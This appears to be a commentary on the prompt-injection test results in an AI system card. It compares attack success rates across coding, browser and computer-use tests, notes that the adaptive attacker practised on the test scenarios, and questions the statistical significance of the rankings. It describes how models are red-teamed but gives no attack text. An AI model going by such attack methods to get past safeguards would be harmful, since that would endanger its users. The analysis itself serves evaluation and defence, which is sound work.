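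Opus 5 dominates Opus 4.8 in this table, and it also did better in a third test, in which the models operated a computer through its screen. Neither Opus 5 nor Mythos 5 dominates the other, because Mythos 5 did somewhat better in the coding test and far worse in the browser test. Sonnet 5 did better than Opus 5 in the coding and browser tests but worse in the computer test, where the attacker succeeded in 4 of 14 scenarios with Sonnet 5 and in 1 with Opus 5.

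In the coding test, the adaptive attacker practised on the same 40 scenarios used for the final measurement, but against an earlier set of models. Anthropic discloses this and considers it generous to the attacker, since real attackers usually can't practise on the exact situation they will face. But if the earlier set included Opus 4.8, the attack was tuned against that model and not against Opus 5, which could account for part of Opus 5's improvement over Opus 4.8.

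The tables highlight the best and second-best scores without taking the margin of error into account, as Anthropic notes beneath them. Some of these rankings could easily be due to chance. For example, the coding attacker succeeded in 13 scenarios with Opus 5 and 7 with Sonnet 5. A paired test could give anything from p = 0.03 to p = 0.26, depending on how many of those scenarios overlap. With Mythos 5, the attacker succeeded in 8 scenarios, and in 11 when Anthropic added a safeguard that checks incoming text. The safeguard is unlikely to have helped the attacker, so differences of about three scenarios may well be noise.

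The same caution applies to an earlier card. VentureBeat reports that in a test of Claude Opus 4.6 operating a computer, attacks succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. With safeguards, the 200-attempt figure was 57.1%. The two 200-attempt figures match 11 and 8 out of 14, and the corresponding test of Opus 5 had 14 scenarios. If the Opus 4.6 test also had 14, the safeguards' apparent benefit after 200 attempts is a difference of three scenarios. Even if those were the only scenarios whose outcomes changed, a paired test would give p = 0.25.

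A report of zero successful attacks should still include a margin of error. With Anthropic's strongest safeguards, no browser attack succeeded against Opus 5 in any of the 129 environments, but the 95% interval for the true rate extends to 2.8%. That interval applies only to environments and attackers like those in the test.

Comparisons with other developers' models are harder, because Anthropic can't control how those models run. The card includes a test with 1,130 fixed attacks from a public competition. Within 15 attempts, the attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic tested its own models without additional safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have additional safeguards. That difference should favour the other developers' models, so it can't explain why Opus 5 did better.

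Anthropic says the result for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro is not directly comparable with the others. That model was one of the targets in the competition, so participants could develop their attacks against it. The test also uses a fixed list of attacks, so it doesn't measure resistance to adaptive attackers.
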